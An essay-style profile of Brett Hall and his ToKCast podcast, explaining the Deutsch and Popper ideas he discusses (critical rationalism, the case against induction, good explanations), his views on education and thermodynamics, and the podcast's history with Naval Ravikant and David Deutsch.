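# Brett Hall: from science teaching to hosting ToKCast

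## Brett Hall and the ideas of David Deutsch and Karl Popper

Brett Hall is an Australian science educator who hosts ToKCast, a podcast about the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. Hall started it in December 2018, and the name is short for "Theory of Knowledge cast". In the listing for *ToKCast*, Hall describes the core of the show as readings from Deutsch's two books with commentary, alongside separate episodes on subjects such as economics and environmentalism. Lövgren, in *The Primacy of People, with Brett Hall (1/2)*, introduced Hall as a "communicator" with degrees in the philosophy and the teaching of science. The word fits because the main ideas come from Deutsch and Popper, and Hall explains and applies them. Lately Hall has also used them to argue against the claim that advanced AI will probably kill or disempower humanity.

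### The book in the bookstore

Hall described discovering Deutsch's work in an appearance on the technology investor Naval Ravikant's podcast. In *Nullius in Verba*, a clip from March 2021, Hall recalls planning at school to take a physics degree, then an astronomy degree, and then become a professional astronomer. One day Hall picked up Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* in a bookstore and started reading. The first chapter put into words what Hall felt the university studies were about. Hall doesn't say what year this happened.

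In *David Deutsch*, Patel introduces Deutsch as the founder of quantum computing. Deutsch published *The Fabric of Reality* in 1997. Its first chapter opens with his disappointment as a child when adults told him that a very learned person in ancient times could know everything that was known, but that nobody could any longer. In *The Theory of Everything*, Deutsch rejects the second claim by distinguishing understanding from memorising facts. Nobody could memorise every recorded position of the planets, but many astrophysicists understand planetary motion as fully as anyone does because they understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, from which the positions follow.

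Somebody who memorises a formula for the planets' positions can calculate more than the archives contain, but still doesn't know why the planets move as they do. Deutsch illustrates this with an imaginary oracle, a gift from an alien scientist, which correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could give it the design of a spaceship and learn that the ship will explode on take-off. To work out for themselves how to prevent the explosion, they would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch remarks that the physical world is already such an oracle, which anyone can consult by doing the experiment.

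So the claim is narrower than it first sounds. Deutsch has no wish to know all 600,000 species of beetle. A few deep theories carry the understanding, and one person can learn them. The book names four, which Deutsch calls strands:

- quantum theory, which Deutsch takes to describe a multiverse, a vast number of parallel universes
- the theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing and the idea of a universal computer
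- evolution by natural selection, in the form Richard Dawkins gave it
- epistemology, the theory of knowledge, in Popper's version

In Times Higher Education's *A new fabric of reality?*, Deutsch argues that nobody can properly understand any of these four theories without the other three. Quantum computers are the most convenient example, because explaining what they do requires both quantum theory and the theory of computation. Ravikant was puzzled that relativity is not on the list. In Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1* (2021), Hall answered that Deutsch guesses quantum theory is the deeper of the two.

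*The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) builds mostly on the fourth strand. Its main idea is that people can keep making progress without limit, because knowledge can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics do not forbid. Each solution brings new problems, so there is no final state. Berry (2011) called the book "profoundly optimistic" in a review, while the reviewer in *Physics Today* found its conclusions "often sweeping". Both descriptions are fair, and the optimism depends heavily on what Deutsch took from Popper.

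### How knowledge grows, according to Popper

Popper (1902–1994) called this philosophy critical rationalism. It is the view that knowledge grows by guessing and then finding and correcting errors, never by proof or by accumulating support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's own shorthand for the process:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory proposed to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors by criticism and testing, and P2 is the new problem that results. The discovery of Neptune illustrates these steps. Nineteenth-century astronomers had a problem because Uranus strayed from the path Newton's mechanics predicted. Adams and Leverrier, working separately, guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and each calculated where that planet had to be. The guess was risky because an astronomer could look there and see nothing.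 Galle, in Berlin, looked and found Neptune, and astronomers then had a new planet to explain.

Tests matter to Popper because a single black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He allowed that in practice one conflicting observation is not enough. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt and kept Newton's theory. Hall agrees with Popper. He told Naval that if a test disagreed with general relativity tomorrow, the sensible course would be to suspect the test, because there is no rival theory to move to. Eddington's 1919 measurement of starlight bending near the eclipsed sun was different because there were two viable theories to choose between. On Hall's account, it refuted Newton's theory without establishing Einstein's as final.

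That last qualification is fallibilism, the view that any idea may be mistaken and none can be finally justified. In *The Reach of Explanations*, Deutsch (2011) treats it as a source of progress, since people who expect errors in their best theories look for them.

### The case against induction

If theories are guesses, then scientists do not get them from observations. Induction is the supposed derivation of general theories from repeated observations, and Popper and Deutsch both say it does not happen. The usual objection is that what people have seen does not logically imply anything about what nobody has seen yet. Deutsch thinks this objection is too mild. Astrophysics is about what stars are, most of which nobody has experienced. Nor does science generally predict more of the same. Before 2000 Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars with a year beginning "19", but on 31 December 1999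 he confidently expected the next year to begin "20", and "19" not to return for 17,000 years, because he knew how calendars work. Even the judgement that something has "repeated" depends on a theory, as when people do not count a sunrise in a mirror as a second sunrise.

Hall's own example is a saucepan of water being heated. If the water starts at 20°C and warms by 10°C every minute, extending that straight line for two hours gives a temperature of 1,220°C (Hall says 1,000°C). In fact, the water stops warming at about 100°C and stays there until it has boiled away, because the heat then goes into freeing particles from the liquid. Somebody who had never seen water boil could not learn this by extending the line, but could learn it by doing the experiment or by first guessing an explanation from which it follows.

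Hall also uses the saucepan example against Bayesianism, the view that reasoning consists in giving ideas probabilities and updating them on evidence. The example is weaker here, because a Bayesian need not assume that a trend will continue in a straight line, and one who had already thought of a plateau could shift towards it as the readings flattened. Later in the same conversation, Hall makes the better argument that the method needs a list of candidate theories and does not create new ones. Hall accepts Bayesian statistics for comparing medicines, but objects to treating it as the way to generate explanations or judge between them. When Patel asked how a successful experiment could fail to raise one's credence in a theory, Deutsch answered that it would supply new arguments against the theory's rivals, including rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

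### Grass, goddesses and the tilt of the Earth

Popper made testability the mark of a scientific theory. Deutsch adds that testability is not nearly enough, and that scientists discard most theories without testing them because they are bad explanations. Hall illustrates this with an example from the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the claim that eating 1 kg of grass cures the common cold. The claim is testable, but Deutsch says nobody will bother to test it, because it doesn't explain how grass would act on a cold and there are infinitely many theories like it.

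Talking to Naval, Hall says that theories that are merely falsifiable are "a dime a dozen". In his example, the patient eats the kilogram and still has the cold, so the proponent replies that 1.1 kg might work. Strictly speaking, the failure has refuted the original claim. But no mechanism ever tied the cure to 1 kg, so the proponent can change the number freely, and we will learn as little from a trial at 1.1 kg as we did from the first one.

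A good explanation, in Deutsch's sense, is one whose details are hard to vary while it still explains what it is meant to explain. Ravikant illustrated this with two explanations of the seasons from *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the Greek myth, the seasons depend on when the goddess Persephone can leave Hades, but another goddess could replace her without changing the predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted about 23 degrees, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and gets longer days and more direct light. This explanation fails without the tilt, and changing the angle to 40 degrees would change the predicted length of a summer day everywhere except at the equator, an error anyone with a clock could detect.

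Hall treats scientific theories as good explanations that can be tested, so in his view good explanations also exist outside science. How widely the idea applies is less clear. Deutsch extends it to music and art, but the Physics Today reviewer was "not fully convinced" by that extension.

### Salmon's objection

Many philosophers have never accepted that science can do without induction. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, says Popper's attempt to do without it was bound to fail. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, gives the sharpest version of the complaint, which concerns practical decisions. Any prediction needs some general premise, but infinitely many general statements fit everything observed so far and make different predictions about the future. Popper's advice is to act on the best-tested one, yet he also insists that a theory's test record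 only reports past performance and cannot be used to predict future performance. Salmon asks why acting on the best-tested theory is then rational. Using its record as a guide to the future would be induction, but without that guide Salmon sees no reason to prefer the theory to a coin toss or a fortune cookie.

Popper replied that nothing is more rational than critical discussion, and that any plan which ignores the best-tested theories will collapse under criticism. Alan Forrester, a Popperian blogger, goes further in the Conjectures and Refutations post *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020). He argues that Salmon wants a justification for predictions, but that no procedure can make a theory more likely to be true. A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should take the lift to the ground floor instead of jumping out of the window. Forrester answered that an unrefuted theory implies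 the jump will hurt, and that the idea that it won't contradicts that theory and so is refuted.

This answers somebody who merely hopes for the best, but not a rival theory that gravity will lapse this afternoon, which has also passed every test to date. Deutsch's addition helps here because nothing in the rival theory explains why gravity would lapse, or why it would do so today rather than next Tuesday, so the theory can be rejected for the same reason as the grass cure. Salmon could still ask why good explanations should be the safer guide to action. Popperians reply that nobody can guarantee it, but Salmon asked only for a reason, and their answer to that still looks weak.

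### Universal explainers and an open future

Hall calls Deutsch's answer to the question "what is a person?" the most profound insight in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch's answer is that a person is a universal explainer, a being that can create any explanation that can be created. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch bases this on Turing's universal computer. He gave Patel a fuller argument, starting with the claim that a brain's hardware can run any program that any computer can run, limited only by speed and memory, which people can extend with technology. No alien or machine could therefore have thoughts that human brains lack the hardware for. If some concept is inherently beyond humans, Deutsch wants an explanation of why, and he says that nobody has offered a good one.

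Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey could not total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered with the example of Hall, who has often talked of wanting to speak Mandarin. Deutsch predicts that Hall never will, because Hall does not want it enough to put in the work of learning it. He says nothing in Hall's brain prevents it, and says the same of the adults in the survey, brain damage aside. This answer shows how the theory can fit the survey but not that the theory is right, and Patel was not persuaded.

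Finally, Hall relies on Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know. As Ravikant said of future knowledge, "If you could predict it, you would have invented it already." Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas societies are not. Hall uses the example of Manhattan, whose skyline nobody could explain without mentioning people and what they know, although the laws of physics are enough to explain the shape of a star.

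The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. It allows conditional predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow", but counts against confident forecasts of progress as much as forecasts of ruin. Hall told Naval that progress is "inevitable as long as we have these good explanations". Deutsch was more careful when he told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that "we won't start declining tomorrow".

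## Education, teaching and the first essays on bretthall.org

Hall planned at school to have a career in astronomy, but he seems to have gone no further in the subject than a master's degree. He also earned qualifications in several other subjects. Lövgren, who hosts the podcast Do Explain, wrote in the notes to their interview that Hall had spent most of his life at university. Those notes date from July 2021 or earlier, since ToKCast rebroadcast the interview that month. Hall published a longer list of his qualifications in November 2025, in the notes to episode 250 of ToKCast.

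| Subject | Hall's list (2025) | Lövgren's list (by 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and philosophy of science | Undergraduate, University of New South Wales | Undergraduate degree in philosophy of science; no mention of physics |
| Science and mathematics teaching | Undergraduate, University of Western Sydney | Undergraduate degree |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | Postgraduate, Swinburne University | Master's degree, with projects in computational astrophysics |
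| English | Postgraduate, Macquarie University, in teaching the language | Undergraduate degree in English grammar |
| Mathematics | Postgraduate, Australian Catholic University | Not there |
| Geology and geophysics | Part of a postgraduate certificate, Macquarie University | Not there |

The two lists differ mainly over English. Both entries may refer to the same Macquarie course, since trainee English teachers study a good deal of grammar, but they could equally be two courses. Neither list gives dates, so it's unclear which of these Hall had finished by the day he was in the bookstore with *The Fabric of Reality*.

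### The jobs, and the question of school teaching

Lövgren writes that Hall worked in Sydney as a security guard (a "mall cop"), did science communication for the University of New South Wales, and later advised "some global educational institutions". Lövgren doesn't name the institutions or say how long any of the jobs lasted.

Neither Hall nor Lövgren names a school where Hall taught, and their biographies give no dates or subjects for any school teaching. Hall's degree in science and mathematics teaching makes some classroom experience likely. Hall's Twitter name, ToKTeacher, is ambiguous evidence, because "ToK" could refer to the International Baccalaureate course Theory of Knowledge, which teachers shorten to TOK, or to the theory of knowledge in general, which is the subject of Hall's podcast. Hall's training, university job, advisory work and podcast are enough to justify the description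 "science educator", but "former schoolteacher" would need better evidence.

### Learning without a bucket

According to Lövgren, Hall used the advisory job to try to "incrementally undo the amount of coercion involved in teaching". Coercion here includes punishment and anything else that makes pupils study things they haven't chosen, such as compulsory attendance, a fixed syllabus and exams. This approach was gradual, whereas some people who share Hall's philosophy call compulsory schools immoral and want them abolished.

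The argument starts from Popper's attack on what he called the bucket theory of the mind, which Hall covered in an introductory episode on Popper in November 2020. *Free to learn*, an essay on Taking Children Seriously, a website about raising children without coercion, defines it as the theory that knowledge can pass "with high fidelity from one mind to another". If minds worked this way, it would make sense to put thirty children of the same age in a room, teach them the same material, use an exam to measure how much they had taken in, and treat any resistance as merely an obstacle to learning.

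On Popper's account, teachers don't transfer knowledge into pupils' minds. If a teacher tells a class that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, a pupil has to guess what that means, and her first guess may conflict with how she has seen feathers fall. She now has a problem, and she comes to understand the lesson by working out that air slows the feather down. The teacher can point out mistakes but can't do the guessing for her. In Popper's scheme the process begins with a problem, P1. A pupil who has no interest in falling objects has a different P1, how to get through Friday's test, and she can solve it by memorising the teacher's sentence.

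So far the argument is strong, but the step from there to less coercion is weaker. Even if learners create their own knowledge, compelling them may not stop them from creating it. Plenty of people learned to read in schools they had to attend, and some became interested in a subject only after somebody made them start it. Popper's theory explains why compulsion can't guarantee understanding, but we can't work out by logic alone how much compulsion harms children.

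Hall has not always discussed the point at length. In a question-and-answer episode of ToKCast in December 2021, a listener asked about "the beef between Popper/Deutsch and the formal education system". Going by the time stamps, Hall spent forty seconds on this question and nearly five minutes on the next, which was about Popperian resources on child rearing.

The main objection to this view of education comes from research on how beginners learn. The psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who is given the equation 3x + 5 = 20 without a method uses up the attention she needs to notice the pattern in searching for one. Someone with practice sees immediately that the first step is to subtract 5. Sweller and others therefore argue that novices do better with explicit instruction and worked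 examples, and that teachers should leave pupils to solve problems alone only once they know more.

The Popperian article *Inculcating consent?*, from Taking Children Seriously, dismisses this kind of evidence on the grounds that experiments now exist to back up "every conceivable view of education", and that people cite the ones they like and ignore the rest. No doubt many do, but that is a reason to look at all the experiments. Followers of Popper especially should welcome a test that might go against them.

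A better reply separates explicit instruction from compulsion. An adult who pays for driving lessons wants the instructor to say exactly what to do, and ToKCast consists of hours of explicit explanation for people who can switch it off. Explicit instruction also doesn't assume that the mind is a bucket, since the listener still has to work out what the speaker means. Experiments with worked examples are evidence against leaving beginners to discover algebra by themselves, but not against letting them refuse to learn it. The hard case is a ten-year-old who would refuse and has no way of knowing what she'll want at twenty. I don't think we can settle that case with a theory of knowledge, and Hall's gradual approach looks more sensible here than abolition, because a school can make one thing voluntary and see what happens.

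### Critical thinking as a school subject

Hall's most direct advice to schools is in *Critically Creative* (2021), an 85-minute ToKCast episode aimed primarily at teachers. In it, Hall criticizes how schools approach "critical thinking", a phrase that had become fashionable in schools and universities over the previous fifteen years or so. Hall says schools treat the idea as new and so are inventing activities, techniques and sometimes entire subjects "on the fly". Six months later, in ToKCast episode 108, Hall added that schools had followed a fashion from universities, where almost every course now promises to develop the skill.

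Schools have reasons to teach critical thinking. School News' *How can we teach critical thinking?* cites a 2013 American survey in which 93% of employers rated a candidate's ability to think critically, communicate clearly and solve complex problems above the subject of the candidate's degree. The Australian Curriculum also includes critical and creative thinking. But the employers were rating the value of three abilities together, and their answers don't show whether a class can teach them.

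Hall does not object to critical thinking itself. The episode includes techniques for it, a two-step way of framing an analysis, and a warning to keep criticism of ideas separate from criticism of people. Hall also returns, "for the 100th time" by his own count, to the example of grass as a cure for colds. He wants students to ask how grass could possibly act on a cold before they go through a checklist about the trial, such as whether it had a control group and enough patients. If nobody can answer that first question, he wants them to stop there.

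The disagreement is clearest in Hall's episodes on *Rationality*, a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker that grew partly out of a university course. Hall enjoyed the book and recommended it to people who could never attend such a course. But Pinker treats knowledge as justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for good reasons. Hall thinks this definition leads people into irrationality because they look for support for their beliefs when they should be looking for errors in them. In practice the two approaches must overlap a lot, since a lesson on spotting bad arguments is useful in both.

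There is some evidence that such lessons work, within limits. *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, a Learning and the Brain post for teachers, discusses a study in which college students who had chosen a critical-thinking course got better at spotting four specific errors of reasoning. The study covered one course with one teacher, the test problems closely resembled the class examples, and the writer found the gains suspiciously large for education research. Hall could accept all this, because on Popper's view it is good to learn to find four kinds of mistake. But the study doesn't show that the students acquired the general skill the universities promise. The writer also points out that such a course takes time that could be spent on something else.

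The creative half is harder to teach because so little is known about it that a school has little to put in a syllabus. Hall's heading for that part of the episode is "Creative thinking: the little we know".

### The essays of 2014

Hall was writing explanations of science well before he started the podcast. The earliest dated essay in a reader's index of bretthall.org is "The Role of Evidence", from 26 June 2014, four and a half years before the first episode of ToKCast. "Light" is dated 1 July, and "Temperature and Heat", "Gravity is not a Force" and "Morality" are all dated 2 July. Three essays in one day suggest that Hall was posting work he had already finished, some of which may be much older.

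Hall begins the essay on evidence with "You can't use evidence to support your theory," a one-line summary of the case against induction. Hall explained the reasoning at more length in June 2021, in the notes to a ToKCast episode about American military footage of unidentified flying objects. Many viewers took the footage as evidence for alien spacecraft. Hall answered that an observation nobody can explain is a problem and not a solution, and that an observation is "evidence for" a theory only if it rules out every other theory. The footage hadn't ruled out camera effects, which the investigator Mick West had used to reproduce at least some of the images. But Hall's standard is too strict. Hall should have said "every rival that anyone has proposed", because no observation rules out rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

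In March 2022, Hall set out a fuller position on morality on the podcast than in the 2014 essay. Hall argued that morality is as objective as physics and consists in solving moral problems, and adopted Deutsch's principle that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". People who knowingly do wrong are a difficult case for that principle. A defender would have to say that they still lack some knowledge, perhaps of how to want something better.

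Hall disagrees with textbooks in several of his physics essays. He says "Light" explains how most of them get the emission of photons "deliberately wrong", a harsh description of simplification. In an undated essay, he argues that experiments usually taken to show electrons behaving as waves make sense only if electrons are very close to what people have traditionally called particles.

The claim in the title "Gravity is not a Force" is standard general relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity pulls objects off the straight paths they would otherwise follow. Einstein Online's *General relativity / Elementary Tour part 1* illustrates the difference with two particles that start out on parallel paths and later meet. On a flat surface, something must have pushed or pulled them together, but on a sphere they can meet without any force. For example, two travellers who leave different points on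 the equator and walk due north will meet at the pole, though each goes as straight as the surface allows. In Einstein's theory, the curvature of space and time brings falling objects together in this way.

### Heat as a verb

"Temperature and Heat" corrects a mistake that almost everybody makes. A writer on a University of Waikato blog describes the everyday account, in which a hot object is hot because it has more heat in it. A kettle's element makes heat, which goes into the water and makes it hot. Hall opens his essay by saying he will use "heat" only as a verb, since one thing can heat another but nothing contains heat.

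The reason lies in the first law of thermodynamics:

ΔU = Q + W

Here ΔU is the change in an object's internal energy, Q is the energy that flows into it from something hotter next to it, and W is the work somebody does on it, for instance by stirring. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules. A flame can supply all of it, in which case Q is 4.2 and W is zero, or a paddle can, in which case Q is zero and W is 4.2. The water ends up in the same state either way, so you can't tell by measuring it which method warmed it. This is why we say the water contains internal energy rather than heat, and heating is one way to increase that energy.

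The distinction between heat and temperature also explains the saucepan example that Hall later used against induction. Heating a kilogram of water from 20°C to 100°C takes roughly 335 kilojoules. Boiling it all away then takes nearly seven times as much energy, during which the water stays at 100°C even though the stove is still heating it. This would baffle someone who thinks of temperature as the amount of heat in the pan. The Waikato writer's definition of temperature as a measure of the internal energy per molecule conflicts with this too, since steam at 100°C has far more internal energy per molecule than water at 100°C.

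Hall adds that using the verb alone is consistent with how thermodynamics views the concept. He is right about the physics, but he overstates how far physicists agree on the usage. Romer (2001), in *Heat is not a noun*, had made the same case to physics teachers thirteen years earlier, and suggested that anyone who needs a name for Q should call it "energy transferred by virtue of a temperature difference". Romer admitted that few colleagues had joined the campaign and that all the dictionaries were against it. Even Mark Zemansky, whom Romer admired for clear writing on thermodynamics, had objected to "heat" as a verb. Romer suggested resolving this by dropping the word altogether.

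### The Rare Earth paper

The site also has a paper on the Rare Earth hypothesis that Hall wrote for the Swinburne master's degree. The hypothesis is that simple life may be common in the universe but complex life is very rare, because it needs an unusual combination of conditions, such as a stable star and a planet that stays temperate for billions of years. Elsewhere on the site, Hall writes that no debate moves as quickly as this one from what we know to what we "would like to be true". The question is difficult because astronomers know of only one planet with life.

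The paper inspired a January 2021 episode, "Are we alone?", about what Hall had learned from various academics about alien life. Hall doesn't mention the paper in the episode, but he linked to it in the notes with a warning that it might be "hard-going and not exactly entertaining". He returned to the subject with Deutsch that July, in an episode about Stephen Hawking's remark that people are "chemical scum" on a typical planet. By then the question had shifted a little, from how rare the Earth is to how well it suits people.

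## How ToKCast began, how it is made and how it found listeners

Hall released the first episode of ToKCast, an 11-minute "introduction to the podcast and this first series", on 19 December 2018. The series was a chapter-by-chapter reading of *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to Hall's (2020) list of early episodes, about ten came out by the end of that month, and the tenth had reached chapter 6.

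Hall soon began releasing episodes less often. He released two in February 2019 and three more on a single day in April, including "Unlucky 13", for which he had to use the backup recording because the microphone failed. By mid-February 2020 he had reached only episode 23, but he released twenty episodes between October 2020 and March 2021.

Discovering David Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* probably helped motivate Hall to start ToKCast. In *Naval Ravikant & Brett Hall on Clubhouse (NavalHouse)* (2021), a recording from the live audio app Clubhouse, he says he found the book in the second year of a physics degree at the University of New South Wales. He could follow the lectures and the mathematics of quantum theory, but not what the experiments implied about reality. The usual answer was Richard Feynman's remark that anyone who thinks they understand quantum theory doesn't. Hall disliked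 that answer, and Deutsch's book gave him an explanation instead, the multiverse.

Hall may well have wanted to pass on an explanation he had needed himself. He recalls telling Deutsch, when they first met, that he didn't understand why people weren't taking Deutsch's account of personhood more seriously. In a May 2024 note on Play Podcasts, he calls the show an "ongoing exercise in optimism, exposition and encouraging rapid progress".

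### Reading aloud, and stopping

In a typical episode, Hall reads a passage from the book and comments on it before reading on. His comments often go well beyond the text. For "Choices", Deutsch's chapter on voting systems, he turned to Popper's own writings on democracy. For "Unsustainable", he compared the broadcasters David Attenborough and Jacob Bronowski, whose philosophies he thinks "could not have been more different", and digressed into Australian and British history. For the last chapter, he spent much of an episode on John Horgan's *The End of Science*, looking for the errors that led Horgan to think science was nearly finished. Some episodes don't cover Deutsch's books, and one is largely a reading of an essay from Hall's website about wages and wealth.

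Hall finds it hard to be brief. When he began a set of short introductions to Popper in November 2020, he set a limit of ten minutes each and exceeded it in the second. An episode from mid-2021, when he was finishing the first series, has 47 minutes of introduction before any reading. By 2023 he was describing an episode on one of Deutsch's papers as "Very brief readings from and lengthy reflections upon" it. In February 2020 he released an introduction to the multiverse chapter with no readings from it, then asked listeners to compare it with a later episode and say which they preferred.

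Chapter 16, "The Evolution of Creativity", is a good example of the method. It starts from a puzzle, which Deutsch summarises in Naval's *The Deutsch Files IV* (2024). At least 300,000 years passed between the first stone tools and the first real progress. If people hardly ever improved anything in that time, creativity can't have evolved to help them innovate. Deutsch argues that they needed it to learn what their elders already knew. Learners have to guess what they are being taught, so learning takes creativity even when the idea is old.

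Hall took three episodes over this chapter:

| Date | Episode | What Hall covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2020 | 44, "Part 0" | About the first page, then creativity, choice, consciousness and free will |
| 8 January 2021 | 46, "Part 1" | How apes, parrots and lyrebirds imitate, and how human learning differs |
| 17 January 2021 | 50, "Part 2" | How memes (ideas or behaviours that individuals copy from one another) evolved in animals, and how people became universal explainers |

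The middle episode covers the step that Deutsch's answer depends on. The lyrebird, an Australian bird, is a superb mimic of sounds. A student who could only reproduce the sound of a lecture, however perfectly, would have learned nothing from it, while one who understood it could explain it in words the lecturer never used. Reading slowly gives listeners time to see why that difference matters and to hear Deutsch's own wording before Hall's version, whereas a summary would probably go straight to the conclusion.

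The slow method also makes it easy to confuse Hall's views with Deutsch's. "Part 0" has the chapter's name in its title, but most of it is Hall's own remarks. He argues, against the writer Sam Harris among others, that denying free will only moves the mystery elsewhere. If a composer did not freely choose a new melody, something in the composer's brain still created it, and nobody can yet say how. Harris could accept that and still deny that the composer might have done otherwise. Hall released these remarks again on the same day as episode 45, and labelled them "solely my remarks rather than any reading". The label was a good idea, because Deutsch's position has changed. He told Hall and Ravikant in 2024 that he had once thought the multiverse more or less solved the problem of free will, but no longer did.

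Ravikant praised Hall on Clubhouse for "explaining and expanding" Deutsch's work while giving Deutsch nearly all the credit. Hall's generosity makes the confusion worse, though, because listeners can't hear where a quotation starts or ends and may mistake one of Hall's additions for Deutsch's.

Having the book open prevents some mistakes. Speaking from memory on Clubhouse, Hall said that a story from *The Beginning of Infinity* was in *The Fabric of Reality*. The story is about people who feared that colour television would end when the world ran out of europium, the element that made the red in old screens.

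### Marletto, Pinker and a second book by Deutsch

By the middle of 2021 Hall was releasing weekly episodes on two more books. One was *The Science of Can and Can't* by the physicist Chiara Marletto, who works with Deutsch on constructor theory. She joined the project after hearing Deutsch give a talk and pointing out to him that he had contradicted himself. Physicists usually describe a system by its starting state and the laws that govern how it changes. The aim in constructor theory is instead to state the laws as rules about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Hall later asked Deutsch whether this resembled Feynman's suggestion that the ultimate laws might be like the rules of a checkerboard, and Deutsch said it could be "just like that".

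The other book was *The Fabric of Reality*, and that series has lasted much longer than the first. On 4 May 2026 Hall released a third part on chapter 13, the second-last in the book, which also included readings from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*.

The series on Steven Pinker's *Rationality* is different because Hall disagrees with much of what he reads. He began it in a friendly way in March 2022, comparing the book to well-written university lecture notes. The next month he reached the chapter on probability and warned that some listeners might find the result an "excruciating close reading".

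Hall prepared for that chapter with an episode about Deutsch's 2015 lecture "Physics without Probability". Deutsch thinks that calling one event more probable than another is like saying it has "more magic", unless a further theory explains what follows from it. In his view of quantum theory, nothing happens at random, and probabilities are a guide to how a rational person should bet. Probabilities in weather forecasts are easily misunderstood. A 30% chance of rain could mean rain for 30% of the day, over 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Hall's notes link to a study of how the public understands such forecasts.

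This is a problem for Bayesianism if its probabilities are supposed to apply to theories. We can say where a die's one-in-six probability comes from, but it's much less clear what would give us a 95% probability that general relativity is true. Hall's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, which was false even though, on the Bayesian account, every experiment confirmed it for centuries before 1919. He exaggerates a little, since astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit. A Bayesian could reply that those centuries of success justified confidence in Newton's predictions, which are still good enough for most spacecraft. I think that reply works for the predictions but not for Newton's explanation of them, which is what Hall cares about.

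Hall has also answered followers of Ayn Rand who defend induction. He does not usually cover the news, and when Deutsch won a share of a Breakthrough Prize in September 2022, Hall announced his episode about it as an exception.

### Two hundred and fifty hours

Hall had published 262 episodes by May 2026, or roughly 250 hours of audio. The median episode lasts 56 minutes. Hall's busiest year was 2022, with 65 episodes, and by 2026 he was releasing about one a fortnight.

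Hall pays for the show at least partly with donations. Listeners can give through PayPal or through Patreon, where he has offered both monthly and per-episode payments.

Hall has wondered whether Popperians put themselves at a disadvantage in attracting attention. In 2024 he pointed out to Deutsch that some scientists promise with great confidence to explain the origin of life or the nature of time, and get more attention, investment and invitations to "some big podcasts". Deutsch agreed that someone "fanatical about getting approval and funding" might do the same, but he prefers people who name the problem they are working on and admit they don't know where it will lead.

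### Ravikant finds the podcast

ToKCast's invitation to a big podcast came about because Ravikant was struggling to understand *The Beginning of Infinity*. The book had sat on his shelf for years. When he reopened it, about a year and a half before the Clubhouse conversation, he decided it was the best book he had read in twenty years, but he couldn't follow all of it. He tried reading Popper and found him even more confusing. Then he asked his smartest friends about the book and found that almost none of those who claimed to have read it really had.

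So he searched online and found a podcaster called "TOK Teacher", who he thought at first was "just someone who likes to talk a lot". By 16 February 2021, when he and Hall appeared together on Clubhouse, ToKCast had been his most-played podcast for six months. He told the audience he had learned more from Hall in the past year than from anyone else.

In that conversation, Ravikant gave his own list of what makes an explanation good, ending with "hard to vary", and asked Hall to correct it. Hall said the last item was the most important. Later they discussed Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. Hall had once met the physicist Paul Davies, whose back-cover praise had helped recommend *The Fabric of Reality* to him. Davies objected to the multiverse because it uses an uncountable number of universes to explain one. Hall and Ravikant replied that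 the razor applies to assumptions, not objects. Nobody rejects our theory of how planets form because it implies vast numbers of planets that nobody will ever see.

Hall and Naval had already agreed to try to make the book's ideas more accessible. Naval collected their first conversations in a 66-minute episode in July 2021, and *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2* (2021) followed that December. Hall's busiest year came right afterwards. New listeners may have encouraged him, or he may have had more time.

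### Questions for Deutsch

Deutsch was the guest on episode 100, on 1 December 2021. Metacast's *Ep 100* (2021) describes it as the complete discussion, nearly an hour and a half long, from which Hall had already released separate "Questions for David". The first question was why testable theories aren't enough. Deutsch answered it in under two minutes, and three months later Hall devoted a whole episode to what a good explanation is.

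Ravikant and Hall then interviewed Deutsch together. Podverse lists a two-part conversation from 2023 and the first three instalments of *The Deutsch Files* from January and February 2024. The fourth came out that October, and Hall also released it on ToKCast with his own introduction.

Hall mostly asks Deutsch to explain or connect ideas, but sometimes he tests them. In the fourth interview, Deutsch argued that children should learn without any compulsory curriculum. Playing devil's advocate, Hall asked whether abolishing schools would exhaust the culture if, for all their faults, they pass on Western traditions to children who might otherwise not pick them up. Deutsch conceded that the old schooling, "horrible and disgusting though it was", did successfully transmit a culture. He thought today's schools were transmitting a hostile one and, despite opposing compulsory lessons, ended up suggesting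 that the government temporarily bring back the curricula of the 1950s.

Hall asked his best question in the first interview, on what he called his "hobby horse". Deutsch had said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest chatbot, was a little better than the version before it. Hall asked why that wasn't progress towards being a person. "I see no creativity," Deutsch answered. The day before, he had asked the program for a picture of Socrates with the young Plato, and mentioned that Plato was a wrestler. It drew Plato without a shirt, and kept him shirtless despite further instructions. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist would have understood the correction.

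Ravikant objected that larger models seem to go from memorising sums to working out a general method of addition. Deutsch compared the models to pupils who practise for maths tests without learning any maths. He said, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", but he didn't expect them to prove it "or anything like it".

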